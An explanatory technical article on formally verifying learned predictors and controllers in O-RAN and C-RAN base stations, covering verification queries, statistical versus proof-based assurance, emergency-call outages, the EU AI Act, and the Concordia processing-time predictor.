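# Formal Verification of Learned Components in O-RAN and C-RAN Cellular Networks

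## Software-run base stations and the meaning of formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, or to find a case in which it fails. Computer scientists have long applied it to conventional software. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers began applying it to trained models only recently. Its use on models inside mobile networks is newer still. Base stations used to be sealed units of special-purpose hardware from a single supplier. Operators now run a growing part of a base station's work as software, including trained models. Some of these models forecast how much computing power a base station will soon need; others decide how to divide radio capacity among competing services.

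The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio to the operator's core network, and through it to the internet. It consists of the base stations and the processing behind them.

### One packet from phone to core

A phone needs permission from the base station before it can send data. The base station divides time into slots of between 62.5 microseconds and 1 millisecond, and the radio band into narrow strips called physical resource blocks. For each slot, a scheduler in the base station decides which phones may use which blocks. The phone then transmits in its assigned blocks, adding redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors.

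Current designs split the base station into three units, and *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) describes what each one does. The radio unit (RU), close to the antenna, turns the incoming wave into digital samples and applies a Fourier transform, which separates them by frequency. It does little else, which keeps it cheap and easy to install. A link called the fronthaul carries the samples to the distributed unit (DU), which does most of the heavy arithmetic. The DU works out which bits the phone sent and uses the redundancy in the transmission to correct errors. It also runs the scheduler and reassembles packets from fragments. Another link, F1, carries the packets to the central unit (CU), which decrypts them, restores their order, removes duplicates and passes them to the core. A separate control half of the CU manages the phone's connection from setup to release.

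Deadlines get shorter closer to the antenna. The scheduler must produce a decision for every slot, and some signal processing in the DU must finish in less than a millisecond (I, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*).

### Pooling, virtualisation and open interfaces

In a conventional network, each site does its own baseband processing, which converts between radio samples and bits, and needs enough computing capacity for its busiest hour. Centralised or cloud RAN (C-RAN) moves this processing into a shared pool. Only simple radio heads stay at the sites, and optical fibre connects them to a data centre up to about 40 km away. Cells in an office district peak at different times from cells in a suburb, so the pool can be smaller than the sum of the separate peaks.

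In a virtualised RAN (vRAN), the base station is a program running on general-purpose servers, often with an accelerator card for the most demanding steps, such as error correction. Virtualisation and pooling are independent, since a pool can consist of dedicated hardware and a virtualised base station can stand alone at its site. They suit each other well, though, because software can scale with demand.

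How much it should grow is harder to say. Tran, Younis and Pompili (2017), in *Understanding the Computational Requirements of Virtualized Baseband Units*, built a small testbed to find out, with one 4G base station running in a virtual machine and one phone attached to it by cable, so that no interference could disturb the measurements. They fitted the time needed to process one subframe (1 ms of 4G transmission) with the formula

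T = α / f + β + 2.508 microseconds,

where f is the processor's clock frequency, α grows with the number of resource blocks in use (from 900 for 25 blocks to 970 for 100), and β grows with the modulation and coding scheme, that is, with how densely the transmission packs its data (from 0 at the sparsest setting to 75 at the densest). The paper gives f in hertz, though the constants only make sense in gigahertz. At 3.5 GHz the formula yields about 260 microseconds for the lightest configuration and about 355 for the heaviest, over a third more. Processor use at the densest setting rose from 72% with 25 blocks to 88% with 100, so load grows with traffic but is nowhere near proportional to it. Below 2.5 GHz the phone and the base station occasionally lost synchronisation.

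These figures come from old equipment and a single quiet link, and the formula is a fit to measurements and isn't presented as a bound on them. Still, the figures show why someone would want to train a model to predict processor time. The time a cell needs depends on how many blocks its phones use and how densely they transmit. Both can change from slot to slot, and a server shared among several cells must provide that time before the deadline.

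O-RAN adds open interfaces, which let an operator buy the radio, distributed and central units from different suppliers. The specifications come from the O-RAN ALLIANCE, which five operators (AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange) founded in 2018 by merging the xRAN Forum and the C-RAN Alliance. They also define a common computing platform, the O-Cloud, on which the software units can run, and two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs) that host third-party applications. Chih-Lin I and colleagues explain that before O-RAN, an operator could set a performance target for a base station, but the algorithm that pursued it typically stayed inside the supplier's software. A RIC lets the operator choose the algorithm as well.

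The non-real-time RIC hosts applications called rApps and works on timescales above one second. The near-real-time RIC hosts xApps, whose control loops take between 10 milliseconds and one second. The A1 interface carries policies from the non-real-time RIC to the near-real-time RIC. The E2 interface carries measurements from the DU and CU to the near-real-time RIC, and control actions back to them. Neither RIC can make decisions for individual slots, because a round trip between the DU and an outside controller may take longer than the time available. Researchers have therefore proposed dApps, which would run beside the DU or CU and complete their control loops in under 10 milliseconds. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *dApps Architecture and Interfaces* (2025) sketches an interface for them called E3. dApps remain a research proposal, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues,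 2026) notes that the current specifications do not yet treat them as a normative tier of control.

| Control loop | Time for one pass | Where it runs | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot scheduling | 62.5 microseconds to 1 ms | Scheduler inside the DU | Which phone uses which resource blocks |
| Real-time (proposed) | Below 10 ms | dApp beside the DU or CU | Beam selection, link adaptation |
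| Near-real-time | 10 ms to 1 s | xApp on the near-real-time RIC | Handover, slice shares, traffic steering |
| Non-real-time | Above 1 s | rApp on the non-real-time RIC | Long-term planning, policies for xApps |

Some of this is already in commercial use. DISH built a new 5G network on Open RAN, and Vodafone introduced it into an existing one. In June, the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) announced its fifth specification release, which adds services for developing and training models across both RICs.

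### Predictors and controllers

A learned predictor estimates a quantity that other software uses. The most urgent kind estimates how long a signal-processing task will run. It has to run on the same server as the DU because, according to *Energy-Aware CPU Orchestration in O-RAN* (2025), both RICs are too slow to schedule individual processor threads. Concordia, a scheduler that lets other programs use the idle time of base-station processors, depends on such a predictor. Predictors of traffic and processor load look further ahead and can run in the slower control loops. The O-RAN design allows for them as a data service that rApps subscribe to.

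Soundrarajan and colleagues study a learned controller, an xApp that manages three network slices. Each slice is a share of the network reserved for one kind of service, here mobile broadband, machine-type devices, or traffic that needs very low delay. Every 250 milliseconds, the xApp receives the bitrate, the number of packets sent and the amount of data waiting in the buffer for the users of each slice. It then chooses how many resource blocks each slice gets and which of three standard scheduling rules the base station should apply within it. The DU still makes the slot-by-slot assignments, but it follows the shares and rules set by the xApp.

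Energy saving can involve both RICs. In an example from I and colleagues, an rApp uses a trained model to work out how far a large antenna array can shrink while service stays acceptable, and sends that limit over A1. An xApp uses current measurements to pick a configuration within the limit, and the DU applies it to the radio unit. Putting a whole cell to sleep at a quiet hour is a coarser decision of the same kind.

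The distinction between predictors and controllers matters for verification. A predictor's error does harm only when something acts on the prediction, and an engineer can sometimes add a margin at that point. A controller's output goes directly to the network and also changes the measurements that its next output will depend on.

### Three kinds of model

A neural network is a function built from layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, give a toy network whose first layer has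 two units,

ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) and ReLU(−5x₁ + x₂ + 2).

For the input (1, 1), the first unit outputs 4. The second unit's sum is −2, so it outputs 0. A second layer turns these values into 0 and 9, and the network outputs −18. If we fix which units are "on" (positive) and which are "off", the whole network becomes one linear formula, which is easy to reason about. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

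A decision tree makes a prediction through a sequence of threshold tests. A tree that predicts running time might first test whether a task has more than eight blocks of data to decode. Each result determines the next test, until the tree reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. Each leaf therefore corresponds to a box in the input space, and one can check a requirement on a single tree by going through its leaves. Practical predictors often add up the outputs of many trees, whose boxes overlap, so there are more combinations of leaves to check.

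Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to act as a controller. At each step t, the network receives a description of the current state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a formula chosen by the designer assigns a reward rₜ. Training searches for a policy, a rule from states to actions, with the highest expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For slicing, the reward might be total bitrate, or the negative of the amount of data in the buffers. Lu and colleagues stress that a controller in a RIC acts on an incomplete picture of the state because its measurements arrive late and in aggregated form. They also note that the standard objective contains no constraints. Because training rewards only the average, a policy can score very well and still do something unacceptable in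 a rare state. Once training stops and the weights no longer change, the policy is an ordinary mathematical function that a verifier can examine.

### The verification query

Eliyahu and colleagues state the basic verification question in the form used by most work on neural networks. A query consists of the network N, a condition P on its inputs, and a condition Q on its outputs that expresses the opposite of what the designer wants. The verifier, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, must determine whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)).

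Suppose an operator requires that the low-delay slice receive at least ten resource blocks whenever its buffer is more than 80% full. N is the slicing controller. P restricts x to inputs where that buffer is between 80% and 100% full, while every other measurement can take any value in its physical range. Q is the condition that the slice gets fewer than ten blocks.

The answer SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and the verifier supplies one. Because Q is the negated requirement, this input is a counterexample. For the toy network above, suppose the requirement is that the output is always positive, so that P allows every input and Q is "the output is zero or less". The input (1, 1) is a counterexample because its output is −18. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists and the requirement holds throughout P. For example, suppose the network is the single unit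 ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1), both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the output must never exceed 4. The sum is largest when both inputs equal 1, where it is 4, so the query is UNSAT. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of trial runs could do.

The argument is far longer for full-sized networks. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take time exponential in the number of units in the worst case. Verifiers reduce the search, but they can still run out of time or memory. They then return "unknown", which is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails.

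A verifier is *sound* if the requirement holds whenever it reports UNSAT. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches a definite answer. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the larger set does not overlap Q, neither does the exact set. If it does overlap Q, the overlap may come only from the approximation, so the verifier cannot give a definite answer. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once on that input, but relying on an UNSAT answer requires trusting the verifier.

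### Four kinds of assurance

Claims that a learned component is "reliable" or "verified" can rest on very different kinds of grounds, and treating these as mere differences of degree causes much confusion.

Testing runs the component on chosen or recorded inputs and checks what happens. Unlike a proof, it can include the complete system with real radios. It can reveal flaws but cannot rule them out, even in situations only slightly different from those tested.

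A statistical guarantee bounds how often something goes wrong. If 10,000 independent trials produce no failure, one can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A predictor's statistical coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls within the predicted bound, is also a guarantee of this kind. Such guarantees apply to future cases only if those cases resemble the sample. Eliyahu and colleagues argue that learned networked systems are especially exposed to this problem because they often operate in conditions that differ from those of their training. More generally, Soundrarajan and colleagues describe probabilistic verification methods as scaling better than exhaustive ones but giving up soundness.

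A proof about the model is an UNSAT answer from a sound verifier. It needs no assumption about how often any input occurs, and it covers inputs that nobody has recorded. It establishes only what the model outputs. The operator in the slicing example would know that the controller grants ten blocks when the buffer is nearly full, but not yet whether the buffer overflows.

To settle that, the proof must include an environment. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, this requires a set of possible states, a condition that identifies the initial ones, a transition relation that specifies which states can follow which, and a property of the resulting sequences. Let q be the data waiting in the buffer and B its capacity. In each step, at most a units of data arrive and some amount leaves. Suppose a verifier has proved that the controller always grants enough blocks to carry a units whenever q exceeds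 B − a. Then a buffer that starts within its capacity never overflows. If q is at most B − a, the arrivals cannot raise q above B. If q is larger, at least as much data can leave as arrives, so q does not grow.

The conclusion is much more useful to an operator than the fact about the controller alone, but it also assumes that arrivals never exceed a and that the granted blocks carry a units. When a phone moves behind a building, the same number of blocks carries fewer bits, so the second assumption fails even though the theorem about the controller still holds. A modeller can include fading in the environment as a random event and use probabilistic model checking to compute the probability of an overflow. The result is exact for the model, but its accuracy for the real cell depends on the accuracy of the fading probabilities.

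## What a failure costs and why testing does not rule it out

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill someone. A car's braking controller meets that definition directly, but a model that divides radio capacity can meet it only through services that depend on the network, such as emergency calls or stop commands to factory machines. The harm from a wrong output therefore depends on how far its effects spread before something stops them.

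### From a late slot to a failed call

*Concordia* (Foukas and Radunovic, 2021) explains that if the DU finishes a slot's signal processing late, the base station drops the packets it was sending or receiving in that slot. Losing ordinary data usually causes a short delay while the network resends it. But some packets carry control information, and losing them can disturb a phone's connection for much longer than one slot. Standard practice is therefore to require the software to meet 99.999% of its deadlines.

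One late slot rarely ends a call, but a long run of them can. A phone that cannot receive its base station's signal for long enough declares the link lost, and then has to re-establish the connection or find another cell. If the neighbouring cell runs on the same overloaded server, it may not respond either.

A bad allocation causes damage more slowly. The slicing xApp described earlier makes a decision every 250 milliseconds, or every 500 half-millisecond slots. If it gives the low-delay slice too few resource blocks, the DU can meet every deadline while the slice's buffer keeps filling. Packets arrive late, and once the buffer is full the network discards them. A voice call breaks up, or an emergency call fails to connect. A machine under remote control may have to stop because its commands arrive too late. The damage can also spread widely, since one near-real-time RIC controls many base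 stations, and identical copies of a model make the same mistake on the same input.

### Two outages that blocked emergency calls

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an employee of the US operator AT&T added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network. Three minutes later, the network entered a protective mode that disconnected every device. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, reported in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) that the outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 calls to 911, and cut off police and fire crews who used the FirstNet public-safety service. AT&T took close to two hours to undo the change. Restoring full service took at least twelve hours because the disconnected phones all tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the registration systems.

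AT&T's laboratory tests had not revealed the misconfiguration or its effect on the wider network, and no colleague had reviewed the change. If anyone ran tests after the installation, those tests did not reveal the misconfiguration either.

The Australian operator Optus had a smaller outage with a worse outcome. On 18 September 2025, engineers upgraded a firewall without first rerouting its traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists this among ten mistakes that Kerry Schott's independent review identified. Ordinary voice calls still connected by another path, RNZ (2025) reported, but calls to the emergency number 000 failed over almost 14 hours. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that around 75% of more than 600 emergency calls failed. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths; Michael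 West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) gives a later figure of two deaths related to unconnected calls.

Learned components did not cause either outage, and neither fault was in a base station, so the two cases show only what is at stake when a mobile network fails. Still, one detail from Optus applies to any system that engineers judge by averages. The company's chief executive said that its monitoring data looked normal after the upgrade and that Optus did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. A few hundred failed calls are easy to miss in a national network's statistics, and they would be just as easy to miss in a slicing controller's test results if its designers looked only at total bitrate.

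### What 99.999% permits

A reliability of 99.999% allows one miss in 100,000 slots. With slots of 0.5 milliseconds, a cell has 2,000 slots a second, so it may miss one every 50 seconds, or 1,728 a day. Over a year, the same percentage would also allow a single outage of just over five minutes. Retransmission can repair the scattered misses, but it cannot connect an emergency call made during the outage.

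Testing to this level seems to take only minutes. Suppose each slot fails independently with probability p. The probability that n slots all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. If p were 1 in 100,000 or higher, a clean run of 300,000 slots would have a probability of at most e⁻³, just under 5%. An engineer who observes such a run, which takes 150 seconds, can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. A single failure during the test would raise the required length to about 474,000 slots, which still takes less than four minutes.

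Neighbouring slots are not independent, because a burst of traffic or a busy processor affects many of them together. Suppose that conditions change once a second, and that each second is either good throughout or bad. Then a 150-second test contains only 150 independent observations, and passing it without a failure shows only that fewer than about 2% of seconds are bad. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, the test would have to run for 300,000 seconds, or three and a half days. If the relevant condition lasts a whole day, as a flood or a festival might, the test would have to run for 300,000 days, or more than 800 years.

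A low overall failure rate can also mask a higher rate in the busiest slots, which matter most. Foukas and Radunovic recorded an hour of traffic from phones to three neighbouring 4G cells near the railway station in Cambridge, England, and found that a single cell was idle in 75% of its slots. In a test of 300,000 slots with that mix, only 75,000 would involve any traffic. If the test found no failures, the failure rate among those 75,000 could still be as high as 1 in 25,000. The busiest 1% of all slots would number only 3,000, so the test could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000 among them.

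### When the conditions change

A longer test does not help once the mix of inputs changes, which statisticians call a distribution shift. Suppose a model misses one slot in 10 million on ordinary days but one in 20 while a stadium empties, and such crowds are present 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year. Its overall miss rate is then about 5 in 100,000, five times the limit. A 150-second test at a random moment would show no misses about 97 times in 100.

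Operators also cause such changes themselves. Lu and colleagues point out that independently developed xApps and rApps may act on the same resources, so each one runs in an environment that the others keep changing. An energy-saving application that switches off part of an antenna array changes the measurements a slicing controller receives, even though the controller itself has not changed. Models trained in simulation are also affected by differences between the simulator and the live network.

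New hardware or software can invalidate a timing result even if the radio traffic stays the same. In one set of five-minute experiments, Foukas and Radunovic ran base-station software alone on its processor cores, with a deadline of 1.5 milliseconds. The processing time at the 99.99th percentile stayed below the deadline in all three cell configurations, a slightly weaker result than 99.999% because it allows one miss in 10,000. They then let a busy web server or database use the cores whenever the base station left them free. The base station kept the highest priority, but its longest delays grew enough to violate the reliability requirement. This happened partly because parts of the Linux kernel cannot be interrupted, so the base station sometimes had to wait to get a core back, and partly because the programs competed for the processor's cache.

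A retrained model is also a software change. After the AT&T outage, the FCC warned operators in a notice that new platforms, software updates and configuration changes can cause outages if they are not carefully prepared.

Rare events are especially troublesome because they tend to happen when people need the network most. A disaster raises the load on the network just as more people call for help. The mass registration after the AT&T failure is an extreme example of a load that doesn't occur on ordinary days, and it kept some 911 calls from connecting well into the afternoon.

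The statistical argument does not hold against deliberate manipulation. Phones report measurements of radio quality to the base station, and a modified phone can report false ones. An attacker will search for an input that makes the learned controller fail, so it does not matter how rare that input is in normal traffic or how many normal slots were tested.

This is the main reason for wanting proofs. A proof does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds under new traffic, rare events and false measurements, as long as the values stay within the range it covers. It gives less protection against new hardware, because a bound on running time generally does not hold after a change of server, although a theorem about how a slicing policy responds to its inputs can.

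### The position under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Point 2 of Annex III covers systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Whether this includes a learned RAN component depends mostly on the definition of "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has just changed.

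The amended Article 3(14), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers that health and safety. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. Under Article 6(1b), however, such a system is still a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, so describing a controller as optimisation does not by itself exclude it.

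The Act has a separate route for AI inside regulated products, including radio equipment. Under Article 6(1c), this route no longer covers a product that needs outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as those concerning radio spectrum.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define the infrastructure category narrowly. A public mobile network can fall within it only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. The AI system must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that optimise a network or predict its load do not, and these include most of the learned components now proposed for the RAN.

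The Commission published this draft in May, two months before the Omnibus became law, and the two are hard to reconcile. Article 6(1b) concerns danger to health and safety and contains no requirement about the physical integrity of infrastructure. The draft's examples also support different conclusions. It treats a system that gives some road users priority at traffic lights as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A slicing controller that leaves emergency calls without enough network capacity could delay ambulances too.

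A model that forecasts load to save electricity is therefore very probably outside the category. There is a serious case for including a controller that a designated operator relies on to keep capacity free for emergency traffic. That case is weaker if an independent backup exists, a factor the Commission's draft takes into account.

For a high-risk system, the Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It does not require formal proof. Article 9, which the Omnibus did not change, requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, so a provider could comply with statistical evidence alone.

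None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postpones the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), Annex III systems in use before 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. Models that operators retrain regularly could lose this exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

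### Does the label "safety-critical" fit?

There are good reasons to think the risk from these failures is overstated. Most learned RAN components affect the network's speed or running cost, which are matters of quality of service. Radio protocols are also designed to tolerate errors. Base stations commonly choose transmission settings so that about one first attempt in ten fails, and they resend the missing data within milliseconds, so losing one slot in 100,000 to a late processor adds little. Phones can often switch to another network. During the AT&T outage, those that attached to another operator's towers could still reach 911. An engineer can also set fixed limits on what a model can do, such as a minimum share for each slice, without analysing the model. The FCC's findings give this last argument some support, since proper controls in the equipment downstream of AT&T's error would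 have prevented the outage.

The harm from a failure depends on which traffic relies on the component and what would catch its mistakes. An error in an rApp that plans capacity for video streaming lowers some users' picture quality. An error in a controller that sets the share of a slice carrying emergency calls is more serious, and the tolerance of the protocols is less reassuring there. Retransmission copes with scattered losses, but it needs resource blocks, which a faulty controller may be withholding. It also cannot help a machine command that expires before the second attempt. Alternative paths do not always help either. AT&T phones that stayed attached to AT&T towers could not reach 911, and the alternative path at Optus kept ordinary calls working but not emergency calls.

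If a fixed rule guarantees ten resource blocks to the low-delay slice whatever the model outputs, an operator has little reason to prove the same thing about the neural network. But ten blocks do not guarantee a bitrate, and guaranteeing a bitrate to every slice may take more blocks than the cell has. Protective mechanisms can also cause harm, as when AT&T's protective mode disconnected the phones. Someone still has to check the limits together with the system around them.

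For processing time, a fixed limit is safe but wasteful. An operator can reserve enough cores for the heaviest traffic and do without a predictor. When Foukas and Radunovic wrote, most deployments ran on completely isolated servers, and in their measurements, cores reserved this way were idle at least 58% of the time on average. A learned predictor can recover much of that capacity, but the base station may need the cores that the predictor releases to other programs.

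## Predicting processing time in shared baseband pools

A base station can safely lend out idle processor cores only if it gets them back before its next deadline, so it must estimate how much work each slot will require. Concordia, which Foukas and Radunovic built at Microsoft, learns to make that estimate from measurements.

In three measured set-ups, each with just enough cores for peak traffic, the cores were idle more than half the time. Three cells that only received data from phones needed four cores and kept them 42% busy. One cell handling both directions needed five cores (38% busy), and two such cells needed twelve (33% busy). Part of the idle time arises because these cells use time division, alternating between receiving and sending, and sending takes far less computation.

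Enlarging a pool has limited benefit because total unused capacity rises even as unused capacity per cell falls. Suppose each of n cells has independent traffic with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The total traffic has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so an operator who provides capacity for k standard deviations above the mean leaves kσ√n unused on average. A pool of 100 cells therefore leaves ten times as much capacity unused as a single cell. In the Cambridge trace, pooling three cells cut the share of empty slots to 20%, but the median slot carried only 0.2 kilobytes, compared with 2.5 at the 99th percentile.

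### How Concordia reserves cores

The work in a slot consists of signal-processing tasks, some of which need the results of others. Engineers represent these dependencies as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows never form a loop. Error correction cannot start until an earlier task has put the received bits back into the form the decoder expects. Other tasks can run at the same time. For example, a large transmission arrives as several code blocks, which different cores can decode in parallel. Decoding takes more than 60% of the processing time for data from phones.

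The predictor takes as input a description of what the software must process in each slot. This description is available at the start of the slot because the base station's scheduler assigned the transmissions. It includes the number of active phones, the amount of data each one sends, the modulation and coding scheme, and the number of antenna layers.

Concordia uses a separate decision tree for each task. Foukas and Radunovic trained the trees offline on 500,000 samples of synthetic traffic, with the base-station software running alone on its cores. For each task, they selected the inputs that most affect its running time, partly by hand and partly with statistical tests. A standard algorithm then chose thresholds that reduce the variance of running times within each group, so that each leaf holds samples with similar running times. The prediction is the longest running time stored in the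 leaf. The paper calls this a worst-case execution time, although it is only the worst case among the stored samples.

Concordia corrects for interference from other programs during operation, without retraining the trees. The thresholds stay fixed, but each leaf replaces its offline running times with its 5,000 most recent ones. A single slow task raises the leaf's prediction at once, and the prediction falls only after 5,000 more tasks reach that leaf. Old measurements can therefore persist for a long time in a leaf that rarely receives tasks.

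The last step turns predicted times into a number of cores. A standard result in scheduling theory gives the idea. Let C be the total running time of a slot's tasks and L the running time of the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. If m cores never stand idle while a task is ready, they finish everything within

L + (C − L) / m.

With C = 2,400 microseconds, L = 600 and a deadline of 1,500, two cores are just enough, since 600 + 1,800/2 = 1,500. Concordia uses a more elaborate algorithm that also works from the longest chain and the predicted time of each task. It repeats the calculation every 20 microseconds, so it can add a core when a task overruns its prediction or when Linux is slow to return a core. If too little time remains, it gives the base station every core in the pool and evicts the other programs.

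### What the tests measured

Foukas and Radunovic tested Concordia with FlexRAN, Intel's reference base-station software, on a 48-core server. In most experiments, they gave the pool eight cores. One set-up had two cells of 100 MHz and a deadline of 1.5 milliseconds, and the other seven cells of 20 MHz and a deadline of 2 milliseconds. The programs sharing the cores were a web server, two kinds of database and a job that trained an image classifier. They had no recordings of real 5G traffic, so Foukas and Radunovic took the fluctuations from their 4G trace and scaled up the volume more than tenfold.

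Concordia met 99.999% of deadlines in both set-ups alongside each of the four programs. FlexRAN's own scheduler reached 99.99% only alongside the training job. Two simpler schedulers that made no predictions also failed, which shows that prediction helps. One of these schedulers added a core whenever a task had waited longer than a threshold. With a threshold of 5 microseconds it took every core and left none to share, at 200 microseconds it reacted too late, and no value in between worked for all traffic loads.

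However, when the web server and both databases ran together constantly, the two wide cells met only 99.99% of deadlines on eight cores, and the authors had to add a ninth core to get back to 99.999%. They also ran eight-hour tests covering 115 to 202 million scheduling events (one per cell per slot), while the other programs switched on and off every 10 to 70 seconds. The number of events overstates the evidence, because neighbouring slots are not independent and eight hours contain only about 720 such switches per program.

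The paper's abstract reports that Concordia recovers more than 70% of idle processor cycles, while its introduction reports up to 70%. The underlying experiment measured the share of the pool's cores that Concordia released, which exceeded 70% when traffic was light. At the highest permitted load, the share was 38% for the two wide cells and zero for the seven narrow ones. The released cores were also somewhat less useful than undisturbed ones. With 83% of the cores, the web server and the databases reached between 72% and 82% of the performance they had with the machine to themselves.

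Foukas and Radunovic acknowledge that the individual predictions are not 99.999% reliable, and a short calculation shows why. If the running times in a leaf come independently from one unchanging distribution, the next one is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 5,000 stored times, so it exceeds all of them with probability 1 in 5,001. That is about twenty times the miss rate allowed for a whole slot, and a slot contains many tasks. The measured 99.999% is therefore the reliability of the complete system, including the recalculation every 20 microseconds and the spare cores it can use.

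### Checking a tree exactly

A single decision tree is one of the easiest learned models to verify. For example, a hypothetical tree might predict decoding time from the number of code blocks (one to eight) and the signal quality (good or poor).

| Code blocks | Signal | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Good or poor | 60 µs |
| 5 to 8 | Good | 140 µs |
| 5 to 8 | Poor | 130 µs |

Every permitted input belongs to exactly one row, so the only possible outputs are 60, 130 and 140 microseconds. Any claim about the range of predictions can be checked against this list. For example, the prediction never exceeds 140 microseconds, but it can exceed 135, because six blocks with a good signal give 140.

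An engineer can also compare leaves with each other. The decoder refines its estimate of the transmitted bits in rounds, and a noisy signal usually needs more rounds. A reasonable property is therefore that, for the same number of blocks, the tree predicts at least as much time for a poor signal as for a good one. The tree violates this property because, for six blocks, it predicts 140 microseconds with a good signal and only 130 with a poor one.

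This could be an accident of sampling. If few training samples had five or more blocks and a poor signal, the longest processing time among them would probably fall short of the true worst case, because a small sample tends to have a lower maximum than a large one. The rule might also reflect a real peculiarity of the decoder, so the engineer should measure that case again before correcting it. Raising the third leaf to 140 would make the property true but would reserve 10 more microseconds.

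The same check works on real trees. The decoding tree that Foukas and Radunovic plot has a few dozen leaves, and a computer can compare every pair almost instantly. However, Concordia changes the leaf values while it runs, so the results may be out of date within hours. One remedy is to build the property into the predictor by always using the larger of the two leaves' stored maxima as the prediction for a poor signal. The property then holds whatever running times the leaves collect later.

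The properties proved about the tree do not establish how long decoding will take. The tree contains no description of the processor, its memory or the operating system, so no analysis of it can show that the hardware will finish in time. For example, suppose six blocks arrive over a poor signal and take 170 microseconds to decode because another program has filled the cache. The slot may be late even though everything proved about the tree is still true.

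### Classical worst-case analysis

In classical analysis of worst-case execution time, the analyst determines which paths through the code are possible and how often each loop can repeat. A model of the processor, including its caches, then gives an upper bound on the time for each stretch of code. The bound for the whole program is the time taken by its slowest possible path, calculated from these bounds. Suppose a decoder stops after at most ten rounds, preparation takes at most 20 microseconds and each round takes at most 15. Decoding then takes at most 20 + 10 × 15 = 170 microseconds. This bound is proven for every input, provided that the model of the processor is correct.

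That condition is hard to satisfy on a shared server, where cache contention and kernel delays depend on programs the operator may not know in advance. A bound covering the worst combination of these could be so long that the pool would have to reserve most of its cores permanently. Foukas and Radunovic note that most of this research concerns embedded systems without competing programs, and that the methods typically give each task one figure regardless of input.

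The Concordia paper compares Concordia with a statistical method that uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from measured running times to a time that a task should exceed only once in 100,000 runs. The method recovered up to 20% less processor capacity than Concordia and shortened the longest delays by only about 5 microseconds. This is a good reason to take the input into account, but it does not show how tight a static bound on the same code would be.

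If C and L were proven upper bounds, and the cores were available when the scheduler requested them, the scheduling formula L + (C − L)/m would give a proven bound on the time for the whole slot. Concordia uses learned estimates in a calculation of this kind, and nobody has proved that those estimates are upper bounds, so a slot can be late even when the calculation is correct.

### Limiting the work: CloudRIC

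Better predictions cannot help when more work arrives than the pool can process. *CloudRIC* (Lo Schiavo, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, MobiCom 2024) therefore lets the pool influence how much data phones may send.

Suppliers commonly give each DU its own accelerator for error correction. In measurements reported in the CloudRIC paper, ten active phones with realistic traffic kept such an accelerator, a graphics processor (GPU), busy less than 12% of the time. An ordinary processor core could decode small transmissions within 1 millisecond using roughly a sixth of the energy, but was too slow for large ones. CloudRIC lets several DUs share one GPU and a pool of 16 cores.

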